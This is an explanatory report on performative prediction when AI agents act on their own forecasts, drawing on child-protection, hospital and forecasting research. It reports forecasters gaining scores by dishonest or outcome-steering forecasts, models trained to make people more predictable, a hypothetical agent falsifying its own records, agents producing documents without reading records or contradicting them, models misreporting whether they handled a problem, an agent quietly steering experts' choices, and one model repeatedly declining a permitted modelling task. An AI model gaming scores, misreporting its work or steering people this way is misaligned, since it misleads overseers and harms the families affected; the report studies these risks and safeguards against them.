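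## What changes in theory when the forecaster also chooses the action?

A forecast is performative if making it changes the chance of the event. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a customer it expects to default. The larger payments then make default more likely. Northampton's supervisors may have produced a similar effect, since more high-risk children entered foster care when supervisors could see the score.

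Let p be the forecast and f(p) the chance of the event once someone has made that forecast and acted on it. The forecast is correct only if p = f(p). There may be one such value, several or none.

In Allegheny, f depends on how screeners and supervisors respond to a score. When an agent acts on its own forecast, f includes the agent's decision rule. A capable agent could therefore work out what each possible forecast would lead to before choosing one.

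### Two correct forecasts, or none

Imagine an agent that handles hotline calls and investigates a family whenever it forecasts at least a 30 percent chance of placement. Placement follows in 40 percent of the cases it investigates and 10 percent of the others. For the same child, the agent would investigate if it forecast 40 percent and leave the family alone if it forecast 10 percent, so either forecast would be correct. The agent cannot choose between them by learning more about the child, because the difference comes from what the agent itself will do.

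A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty for a forecast of p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the unpredictability of the event. A correct forecast removes only the first, so the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if the agent investigates and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if it does not. An agent rewarded only for accuracy does better by forecasting 10 percent and closing the case, and the child's need for protection does not enter the calculation.

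The same reward can also favor too much intervention. An outcome is hardest to predict when its chance is 50 percent and gets easier to predict toward either extreme. If 95 percent of investigations ended in placement, the penalty for investigating would be about 0.05, and the agent would score best by investigating everyone.

Acting can also have the opposite effect and make harm less likely. The agent forecasts the chance of harm and sends help if the forecast is at least 30 percent. Harm follows in 40 percent of cases without help and 10 percent with it. If the agent forecasts 40 percent, it sends help, and the true chance becomes 10 percent. If it forecasts 10 percent, it sends no help, and the true chance is 40 percent. Every forecast of 30 percent or more is too high and every lower one is too low, so no single forecast is correct.

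An agent rewarded for accuracy does best here by forecasting exactly 30 percent, which brings help and a penalty of 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13. Any forecast that withholds help carries a penalty of at least 0.25. The child gets help, but anyone who reads the forecast will think the remaining danger is three times what it is.

No correct forecast exists here because the threshold is sharp. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that at least one correct forecast exists whenever f is continuous. For example, the agent could help more often as its forecast rises, reaching one child in three at a forecast of 30 percent. Harm would then follow in 30 percent of those cases, as forecast. But two in three of those children would go without help that would have cut their risk by three-quarters, so a forecast can be correct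 even when the policy is bad.

### Retraining, and why a stable forecast need not be good

Agencies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. In the simplest case, each new forecast is f(p), the rate observed under the previous forecast p. In the example with help, the forecast would alternate between 40 and 10 percent, and the agent would help one group of families but neglect the next. In the placement example, the forecast would move to 40 percent and stay there if it started at 35, or to 10 percent if it started at 25, so the agent's treatment of families from then on would depend on its first guess.

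A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the penalty for errors is smooth and strongly convex and the data is not too sensitive to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

Even if it settles, the result may be bad. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw money if the forecast worries them, so that

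f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all correct. If the newspaper keeps retraining, a forecast that starts at 59 percent drifts down to 10 percent, while one that starts at 61 percent drifts up to 90 percent and the bank probably fails. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at both end points, so the score doesn't favor the one where the bank probably survives.

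The newspaper would have trouble noticing that it had ended up with the worse outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data a model produces is enough to check whether that model is stable, but finding the best model requires knowing how people would have responded to all the others.

These convergence results require the model's influence to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows what can happen when it is large. One example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions. Say a video's quality accounts for two minutes of watching, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5. Plain retraining then gives predictions of 2, 5, 9.5 and so on without limit. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions, with strength δ,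 which changes the next prediction to

(2 + 1.5p) / (1 + δ)

With δ = 2, this settles at 1.33 minutes. A video with twice the quality settles at 2.67 minutes, so the platform ranks the two correctly despite its influence.

The predictions themselves are wrong, however. When the model predicts 1.33 minutes, people watch for four. That is harmless if the platform needs only a ranking, but an agent weighing the chance of harm against the cost of acting needs accurate predictions. The ranking can also be wrong if the model influences some cases more than others. The "signal" that retraining recovers is the part of the recorded outcome that the model does not affect. In child protection, that would include any tendency among teachers to report some families more readily than others.

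### How a model can do harm and stay accurate

An agency may not be able to detect a harmful model by watching for a drop in accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with good prospects, who mostly have slow-growing tumors. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helped most.

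An invented example shows how using the model can raise its measured accuracy. The hospital has been treating 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast ones. Of those with slow tumors, 60 survive with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumors, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. The model ranks patients with slow tumors as more likely to survive, and its AUC is 60 percent when everyone is treated. If the hospital uses the model and stops treating fast tumors, 20 more patients die and the AUC rises to 71 percent, because the additional deaths are all among patients the model ranked as less likely to survive.

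Conversely, a model can look less accurate when treatment works on high-risk patients, just as it can when help for families works. A manager who looked only at accuracy would therefore drop the useful model and keep the harmful one.

Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where that made no difference to outcomes. Their proofs cover the case where the model uses one yes-or-no fact and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. But the underlying reason applies generally, since a forecast of what happens under the old treatment should become wrong when a better treatment works.

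### Rewards for making people predictable

A forecaster can also gain by being slightly dishonest. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues. The only correct forecast is 75 percent, with an expected penalty of 0.1875. If the forecaster says 83.3 percent, the chance of heads rises to 76.7 percent and the expected penalty falls to 0.1833. The forecast is nearly seven points too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the penalty by more than the error raises it.

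Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the chance of an event varies smoothly with the forecast, then under fairly mild conditions the forecast with the best expected score is almost never correct. In their simulations, that forecast was often wrong by more than five to ten percentage points. For yes-or-no events, they design scoring rules that make the error as small as they like, as long as the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible for events with three or more outcomes.

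Whether an AI system influences outcomes to make them easier to predict depends on how developers train it. Fitting a model to past records does not favor forecasts that make future outcomes easier to predict, because the recorded outcomes are already fixed. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what happens when developers add a second layer of training. In their simplest test, a model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other became less variable at the next step and therefore easier to predict.

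Models with ordinary training almost always gave the intended answer. The researchers then trained many models in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This method, population-based training, is a normal way to tune a system, but it often produced models that gave up accuracy now to make the future more predictable. In a simulated news service, population-based training improved prediction accuracy sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further.

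Moving the models between copies of the environment, so that each model's manipulation benefited the model that replaced it, nearly eliminated the behavior in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. The researchers designed all these environments to reward manipulation, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often it is rewarded elsewhere. They show that a change in training can bring out the behavior even if the measure of success stays the same.

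*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways this could arise. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Companies might keep whichever systems have the best records. A system trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can affect events, or developers might adopt new training methods.

### A separate forecast for each action

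An action-conditional forecast gives one number for each action the agent could take. In the example with help, the agent would forecast a 40 percent chance of harm if it does nothing and 10 percent if it helps. Both numbers are correct whichever action it takes. The difference between them means that help prevents harm for 30 children in 100, and the agent or a person supervising it can compare that benefit with the cost. The 40 percent is the Y(0) that Coston and colleagues tried to recover from Allegheny's records.

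Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that a correct set of forecasts, one for each possible action, always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. In their Covid-19 example, a single forecast of many cases may lead governments to impose social distancing, which prevents those cases and makes the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts with and without distancing can both be right.

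Conditional forecasts do not fix a badly chosen target. In the placement example, the correct forecasts of placement are 40 percent with an investigation and 10 percent without one, so an agent told to minimize placements would never investigate. To know whether an investigation would help, the agent would need to forecast harm under each option.

Conditional forecasts also create a new opportunity to mislead, as Othman and Sandholm first pointed out in 2010. Suppose an agency must choose between two programs for a family and takes the one with the higher forecast of success. The true chances are 50 percent for the first program and 25 percent for the second. If the forecaster is honest, the agency picks the first, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first has only a 20 percent chance, the family gets the worse program, and the expected penalty falls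 to about 0.19. The false forecast is never scored, because nobody sees how the first program would have turned out.

Forecasters can still gain by lying when they are paid to improve on each other's forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Earlier forecasters put the chance of a profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing for repeating the existing wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar, and the expert gets paid for correcting the solar forecast.

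### Why some choices must be random

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision-maker can give a forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. The decision-maker must also adjust the score for that chance. If π(a) is the probability of taking action a, and S(a) is the expected penalty for the forecast about that action, the decision-maker divides the penalty by π(a) whenever it takes a. The forecaster's total expected penalty is then the sum over all actions of

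π(a) × S(a) / π(a) = S(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster cannot gain by steering the choice. In the two-program example, the agency might choose the program with the higher forecast 90 percent of the time and the one with the lower forecast 10 percent of the time. An honest forecaster expects a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Claiming 20 percent for the first program raises the expected penalty to 0.53, whichever program the agency is more likely to pick.

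An honest forecaster would still need randomization, because it can be wrong about an action that nobody takes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. If the technology improves, some of these patients might benefit, but the hospital would never see this in its records. Similarly, an agent that stopped investigating a certain type of family could not learn from its records whether investigating them would help.

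Randomization gives some people the option that looks worse. In the two-program example, the average success rate falls from 50 to 47.5 percent. An agency could randomize less, but it would learn more slowly. If it chose the second program for one family in 100, it would need about 10,000 families to see 100 results from it. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, or may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

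### Ways to reward honesty with less randomness

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a decision-maker who follows an expert's recommendation and then pays according to the result. An expert who receives a share of the decision-maker's benefit does best by recommending the best action, but can still be careless about the exact probabilities. Boeken and colleagues show how to correct this by adding a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, or it could tempt the expert to recommend a worse but more predictable one. This method requires a numerical measure of benefit, and a child-protection agency that had one could have used it instead of placement from the start.

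Another of Boeken and colleagues' methods is to score only the forecast's error and leave out the unpredictability of the event. If an agent takes the same action in n cases with a forecast of p, and the event happens in a share r of them, its penalty is

(p − r)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1)

The second term corrects for the random variation in r, so a correct forecast now has an expected penalty of zero whatever the true chance is. In the placement example, the agent would no longer score better by closing cases, because the expected penalties of 0.24 and 0.09 would both become zero. However, the method requires several results for each action the agent takes, and it still cannot check forecasts about actions the agent never takes.

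These methods go beyond ordinary scoring rules because, as Boeken and colleagues prove, no ordinary rule guarantees honest conditional forecasts in general, even about the action that is taken. A correct forecast might lead to an action with unpredictable results, while a false one might lead to an action whose results are easier to predict.

Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each one on how much better it does than the others. If a forecaster steers the decision toward a predictable action, the others' scores also improve, so it gains nothing. Hudson proves that the decision-maker can then always choose the best action without randomizing, and the method worked in a small simulation. But the main proofs assume that every forecaster has the true probabilities. Two copies of the same AI model might make the same mistake, and comparing their forecasts would not reveal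 it.

### Assumptions that a real agent may break

Conditional forecasts work only if the forecast affects the outcome through the action alone. An agent might investigate two families, one with a forecast of 35 percent and one with a forecast of 80 percent, but search the second family's records more thoroughly. Both actions count as "investigate", so the chance of placement after an investigation again depends on the forecast. The developers could define actions more narrowly, but then each action would need its own data. An agent that takes ten steps with three options at each has 59,049 possible sequences of actions, and no agency could try them all at random.

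In the basic theory, Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed, regardless of what happened before. But in child protection, an investigation adds to a family's file and can change how the family behaves when the agency next calls. Hardt allows the response to change over time and finds that, if the penalty on large predictions is strong enough, the effect of the starting point still fades with repeated retraining. The forecasts may nevertheless keep changing without settling at a single stable point.

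The scoring methods assume that outcomes are recorded correctly. The dental agent in the first section logs missed appointments itself, and if the practice rewarded it for accurate forecasts, it could improve its score by recording what it had forecast instead of what happened. Randomizing its actions would not reveal the false records.

The results about incentives describe which behavior earns the best score, but they don't establish that an agent will find or pursue that behavior. Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster that knows exactly how its forecasts affect events, and a weaker system may miss the chance to gain from those effects. Developers may also reward an agent for finishing tasks or closing cases quickly, and not for accuracy. Such an agent would have no reason to make families predictable, but it could have a reason to forecast a low risk for any family whose case would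 take a long time.

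## How do today's AI agents handle these problems when tested?

An AI agent that builds its own forecasts from an agency's records must account for decision dependency, the effect of the agency's past decisions on the recorded outcomes. Zhang and Coston tested whether large language models, which run today's agents, account for this when they write prediction software.

### Building a predictor from a short request

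Eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic received a description of a dataset, ten example rows and a request for Python code. In the child-welfare task, the data were invented hotline calls based on Allegheny's. The description mentioned that families whom staff screened in were investigated and offered services. The request was for a model that would predict re-referral and "inform future screening decisions". The other two tasks were to predict patients' health-care costs, for a program offering extra care, and jobseekers' earnings, for a training program.

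For all three decisions, an agency needs to know what would happen to each person without the intervention. Zhang and Coston counted code as correct if it estimated this in one of three ways. The code could train a model only on people who did not get the intervention. It could use the intervention as a predictor and set it to "no" for every forecast. Or it could leave out people who got the intervention and give extra weight to similar people who did not.

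Each model answered each version of a request 30 times, and the versions differed in how much guidance they gave. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were tested in August 2026, and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in September.

| Guidance in the request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First six | 0% | 0% | 20% |
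| None | Newer five | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How the intervention might affect outcomes | First six | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| How the intervention might affect outcomes | Newer five | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | First six | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | Newer five | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 51 percent for child welfare averages two very different groups of models. With that guidance, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote correct code in 89 of 90 responses, and the three weaker models did so in 2 of 90.

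Zhang and Coston conclude that a fairly simple description of how decisions affect outcomes is enough for the newest models. But their description was a strong hint, which only someone who had already noticed the problem would write. It said that screening a child in might have protective effects, that the model could learn from past screening decisions, and that the finished tool should not take screening decisions as input. The results with guidance show that the models can apply the right method, but the results without it better indicate what an agent would do for a county unaware of the problem.

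### Models that named the problem and ignored it

Without guidance, the newer models mentioned the problem far more often than they fixed it. These are the counts for child welfare, out of 30 responses each:

| Model | Text named the problem | Code handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 0 |

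Of the 150 responses, 86 (57 percent) explained in the text that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but their code did not account for this. Of those 86, 63 also warned that the code did not estimate risk without an intervention. These 63 are arguably fair answers to a request for a model of re-referral, and an analyst who read the warning would know what to fix.

An agent that acts on its own forecasts may have nobody who reads its warnings before it acts. If it wrote in a log that its forecasts were too low for families who usually get help, and then closed those families' cases, the warning would not protect them.

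Asking a model whether its code is sound is not a reliable check either. Zhang and Coston asked the first six models how confident they were that they had dealt with the problem. They asked twice about the same code, in slightly different wording, once for a percentage and once for an answer in words. Both times, the models could answer that they had not tried to deal with it. In 331 of 1,260 cases, a model said it had not tried when asked for a percentage but gave a level of confidence when asked for words.

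### How much weight the scores can bear

Zhang and Coston never ran the code, so the code in a response that counted as correct might still crash or predict badly. The models also had to answer in a single reply. An agent that could open the full dataset, test its code and ask the county questions might do better.

Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses, including its own. On a sample from the newer models, it agreed with one of the researchers about the code in 104 of 105 cases, so the 23 percent figure is reliable. The 57 percent figure is less certain because they agreed in only 95 of 105 cases on whether the text named the problem, and they would often have agreed by chance, since most responses did name it.

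The health-care result may matter least, even though it looks like the worst failure. Only about 0.9 percent of the patients were in the care program, so ignoring its effect would cause a tiny error on average, though possibly a larger one among the sickest patients. In the child-welfare data, staff had screened in about half the children. For the real Allegheny data behind that task, Zhang and Coston report that 25 percent of children had another referral within six months, and estimate that 30 percent would have if staff had screened everyone out. A model that ignored the screening decisions would predict about five points too low on average.

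Even the correct method assumes that the records include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. When the newer models were told to learn only from people who had not received the intervention, they mentioned any such assumption in 21 percent of responses. However, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29 of 30 child-welfare responses.

Clear instructions may also help less when a model has expectations about the answer. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents the same medical evidence of harm under different labels. The agents always concluded that the exposure caused disease when it was labeled alcohol, but did so 88 percentage points less often when it was labeled as something they did not expect to cause disease. Stating exactly which effect to estimate cut the gap to 72 points, and also pointing out which measurements came after the exposure cut it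 to 54. An agent that expected a certain kind of family to be dangerous might also let that expectation influence its choice of analysis, but this experiment did not involve families.

### Poor targets and caseworkers' notes

Zhang and Coston told the models which outcome to predict, so they did not set out to test whether a model would object to a poor proxy, but their health-care task provides some evidence. It used cost as the target, which had made the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied underestimate Black patients' needs. In a preliminary check, Claude Opus 4.8 linked cost to past differences in access to care in six of 30 responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in four of 30. GPT-5 and its smallest version did so in none of 60 responses. Two of the Opus responses named a source, so the model may have been recalling the original study instead of working the problem out.

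GPT-5.6 Sol also declined 43 times to build a model that scored individual children, because of concerns about ranking families. None of the newer models declined.

Other researchers have used language models to make predictions directly. Zhang and Coston report that Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) predicted housing placements from ordinary records and outreach workers' notes, and found that further training on summaries of the notes could improve both accuracy and measures of fairness. But housing placement, like foster placement, is a flawed target because it is partly the agency's own decision. Moon and colleagues (2026) studied language tools for following the progress of child-welfare cases. They saw ways the tools could help workers find relevant information, but parts of the work still required professional judgment.

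### Agents with vague instructions

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested how agents handle open-ended instructions, such as a manager's request to look through some files and see what needs doing. They built four sets of files, for a city budget, hospital staffing, a college course catalog and waterway monitoring. Each contained unfinished business, such as a review awaiting a decision or figures that did not match. Ten models could read and write files for up to 50 turns. Nobody replied to them, and nothing changed unless they changed it.

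With open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records in 96.9 percent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 percent. When asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86 percent of runs but read the records in only half. So in at least 36 percent of the summary runs, they produced something without reading the records, which should worry an agency that takes a finished document as a sign that the work was done.

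The low rate of production is not necessarily a fault. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. Asking for one is often the right response to a vague request, but nobody could answer in these runs.

Most of the models were small or old, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, so the averages are weak evidence about the agents an agency would buy today. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models, behaved very differently when the researchers told it to look at the files and see what needed doing. It worked on some of the unfinished business in 87 percent of 60 runs, and in 35 percent of the runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records. No other model did so under this prompt. An agent that rarely acts has few chances to make such mistakes, so agencies cannot assume that stronger models will be as cautious as weaker ones. None of the scenarios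 involved forecasts about individual people.

### Experts who followed the agent

If a person supervises the agent, its influence depends on how often the person follows its recommendations. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial with 50 analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deciding whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advice program for its members.

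*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts had to make, each with two reasonable options: whether to measure productivity per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, which of two ways to compare farms, whether to cover all members or only those enrolled, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favor, and the agent argued honestly for that option.

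The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, when 50 percent would have meant the agent had no influence. When they were choosing how to measure productivity, the figure was 92 percent, according to Zhang and Coston. The same kind of choice led Allegheny to predict placement and the hospital software to predict cost.

The agent also had a preference about whether the final recommendation should be to expand the program or end it. That preference had a smaller direct effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis. If the result holds up, an agency that checked only how often staff rejected an agent's final recommendation would miss much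 of the agent's influence.

The analysts' accounts would not have revealed it either. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Caseworkers in Douglas County were much harder to sway, but they had already discussed each case when they looked up the score. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that Claude Code stated its preference first in 77 percent of decisions. Order cannot be the whole explanation, because analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. The agent could also give reasons for its preference, which a score cannot do. It may also be easier to give up a preference for one reasonable statistical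 method than a judgment about a child's safety.

The researchers had told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent might do so less firmly. But KIberblick reports that without such instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many agencies used the same model, its tendencies could push all their analyses in the same direction, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

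Following the agent could still be sensible. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports serious flaws in 55 percent of analyses done without AI and 6 percent of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. All 50 analysts in the trial used the agent, so this comparison did not come from the random assignment, but the gap in quality is large.

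IT之家 also reports that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how far analysts followed the agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In it, 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions, while experts more often broke up the task and checked the agent's work. Expertise may help people catch errors but not protect them from the agent's influence when both options are reasonable. The difference may also be due to chance, since the first study had 50 people and the second had 20.

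People are giving agents larger pieces of work. Anthropic's research on coding sessions found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, as people increasingly had agents run code and analyze data from start to finish. This finding does not show how often people let an agent act without approving the step first, which would be closer to the override rates from Allegheny.

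### People who behaved as an "AI" predicted

A forecast can also affect the people it is about. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 1,305 people. In the main task, a participant could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The prediction was already final, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

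In the second experiment, over 40 percent of participants gave up the extra dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15 percent when they thought the contents were random. In a third experiment with everyday scenarios, a human expert's predictions had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's, so the effect is not specific to AI.

In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results after each. The "AI" always gave one answer for half of the people and the other answer for the rest, without predicting anything. Yet its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, because people for whom its answer was always "both boxes" increasingly took both.

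Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people may have learned from the payments instead. When the AI predicted both boxes, the second box was empty, so anyone who took only that box got nothing. In the other group, people who took one box got $3 rather than nothing, and their behavior did not move toward the prediction. The experiment still shows that a predictor's record can improve without any change to the predictor.

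### What these experiments did not test

None of these studies let an AI system act on its forecasts, see the records change as a result, and then learn from the new records. Kozachek and Srivastava's files changed only when the agent wrote to them. Naito and Shirado's experiment had repeated rounds, but its predictor never learned. Zhang and Coston asked for a model only once, using records that human decisions had already shaped.

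An agent that passed Zhang and Coston's test could still fail in a loop. Suppose a county receives 100 referrals a year for families with earlier reports and 100 for families without. If the county left them alone, it would get another report on 50 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Human staff have screened out some families of both kinds, so an agent that learns only from screened-out cases estimates both rates correctly. It then investigates every family with a forecast of 30 percent or more.

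By the next year, all the screened-out families are ones without earlier reports, so an agent that refits its model to that year's cases alone has no example of a family with them. A model built like Allegheny's would then give earlier reports no weight and forecast a 20 percent chance of another report for every family. The agent would close every case, see half of the families with earlier reports reported again, and go back to investigating such families the year after. Its forecasts would be badly wrong every other year, even though it always used a method that Zhang and Coston count as correct. Keeping older records would help until they went out of date.

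An agent might notice that it had no recent examples of such families and either keep its old forecast or ask for help. Researchers could test this with a simulated hotline in which they know how much danger each child is in, but the agent sees only the records its decisions produce.

Several other findings from public agencies also lack a counterpart in these studies:

- **Uneven searching.** Police find more drug crime where they patrol more. No experiment here let an agent decide where to look and then tested whether it mistook the extra discoveries for extra danger.
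- **Catching a faulty forecast.** Allegheny's screeners often resisted scores that were too low. The analysts who worked with Claude Code chose between two reasonable options, so their choices cannot show whether they would have caught a wrong one.
- **Defaults.** In Allegheny, the "mandatory" label changed decisions more than ordinary scores did. These studies did not compare an agent that acts unless someone stops it with one that waits for approval.
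- **Effects on the people concerned.** The Colorado trial followed children's hospital visits. The agent studies measured code, documents and choices, and none followed families, patients or benefit claimants to see whether they were better off.

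## Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Most of the evidence about safeguards comes from agencies, courts and hospitals where a person made the final decision. There is good evidence for randomized holdouts, little for limits on irreversible actions, and mixed evidence for human review, which governments often rely on.

### Withholding the score at random

If staff see a score in every case, the agency cannot tell whether the score changes anything. In a randomized holdout, the agency withholds the score in a random share of cases and compares the results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that began in 2017. Software scored every case in which a judge had to set bail, and chance determined whether the judge saw the score. On average, seeing it made a negligible difference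 to the judges' decisions and to what defendants did later. The Colorado trial used the same basic design and found that children were better off when staff saw the score.

The main drawback is the time this takes. Suppose 5 percent of children come to serious harm without a score and 4 percent with one. A county that withheld the score in one referral in ten would need about 4,100 referrals without the score to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. At Allegheny's 2017 rate of 11,751 discretionary referrals a year, this would take about three and a half years. If the score works, some children will also come to harm during that time because staff did not see the score.

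A more limited version randomizes only close calls. Liu and colleagues mention an early study of people whom a model expected to stay unemployed for a long time. When a program could not take everyone at the cut-off, it could choose among them at random. This does not deny help to anyone with a clearly stronger claim, but it gives no information about people far from the cut-off. The US tax authority has covered those cases too, by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, including people whom a model would never have picked.

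For an agent, the equivalent is to send a random share of cases through the old process. The agent could also occasionally choose at random between actions its supervisor considers acceptable. Separate software should make these random choices and record their probabilities, so the agent cannot keep difficult cases out of the comparison.

### Outcomes that someone else records

An agency that records its own outcomes can look successful by changing what it does or what it writes down. This made hospital records a useful check on child-protection scores in Allegheny and Colorado.

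Outside researchers can also correct a developer's claims. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, reported an AUC of 76 to 83 percent for its model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2021 study found an AUC of 63 percent. According to Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients.

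Linking records from two institutions takes money and legal permission, and the other institution may see only a small part of the harm.

For the dental agent, the receptionist's log of arrivals would provide an independent check, as long as the agent could not change it. A second AI system that checked only the agent's own notes would not be independent.

### A forecast for each action

A single forecast reflects both the danger someone is in and what people do about it. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of pneumonia, where seemingly accurate predictions of low risk can mislead the staff who prioritize patients. This could happen if some patients had low death rates only because hospitals had always treated them urgently.

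For liver disease, Liu and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead forecast how long each patient would survive without a transplant, with an immediate one, and with a delayed one. The patient who would die soonest without a transplant may not be the one who would gain the most from one.

There is little evidence that such forecasts help in practice, although the mathematical case for them is strong. In one large pilot, researchers gave a randomly selected group of employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the program likely to help each jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so the pilot showed little about whether the suggestions were good.

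An agent would use its own forecasts without persuasion. Before it acted, its developers could require it to log a forecast for every action it considered, including doing nothing. They could then check the forecast for the action it took against what happened. Checking the other forecasts would require the random choices described above. The agent would also need enough past cases of each action to make a reasonable forecast.

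### Green's case against relying on human review

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. In London, for example, police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explaining a system's output is a common remedy, but explanations have led people to trust the system more even when it was wrong.

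Green also objects that requiring review makes a bad tool look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, but letting it change sentences raises the concerns that led the court to insist on discretion.

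Human review can also shift blame from the system to the people who check its output. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

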